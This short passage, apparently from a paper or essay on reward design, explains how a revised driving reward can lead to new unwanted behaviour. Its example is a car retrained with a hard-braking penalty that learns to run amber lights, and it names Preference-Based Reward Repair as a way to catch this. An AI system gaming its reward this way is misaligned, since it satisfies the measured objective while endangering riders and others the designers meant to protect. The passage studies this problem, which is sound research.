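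The underlying problem does carry over, because a revised reward can lead to behaviour that the audit cases don't contain. Suppose riders' choices show that a driving reward ignores comfort, and the designer adds a penalty for hard braking. The revised reward agrees better with the riders' choices on every recorded drive. But the retrained car may learn to avoid hard braking by driving through amber lights, which it never did in the recordings. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, might catch this because it collects new preferences on the retrained system's behaviour in every round.
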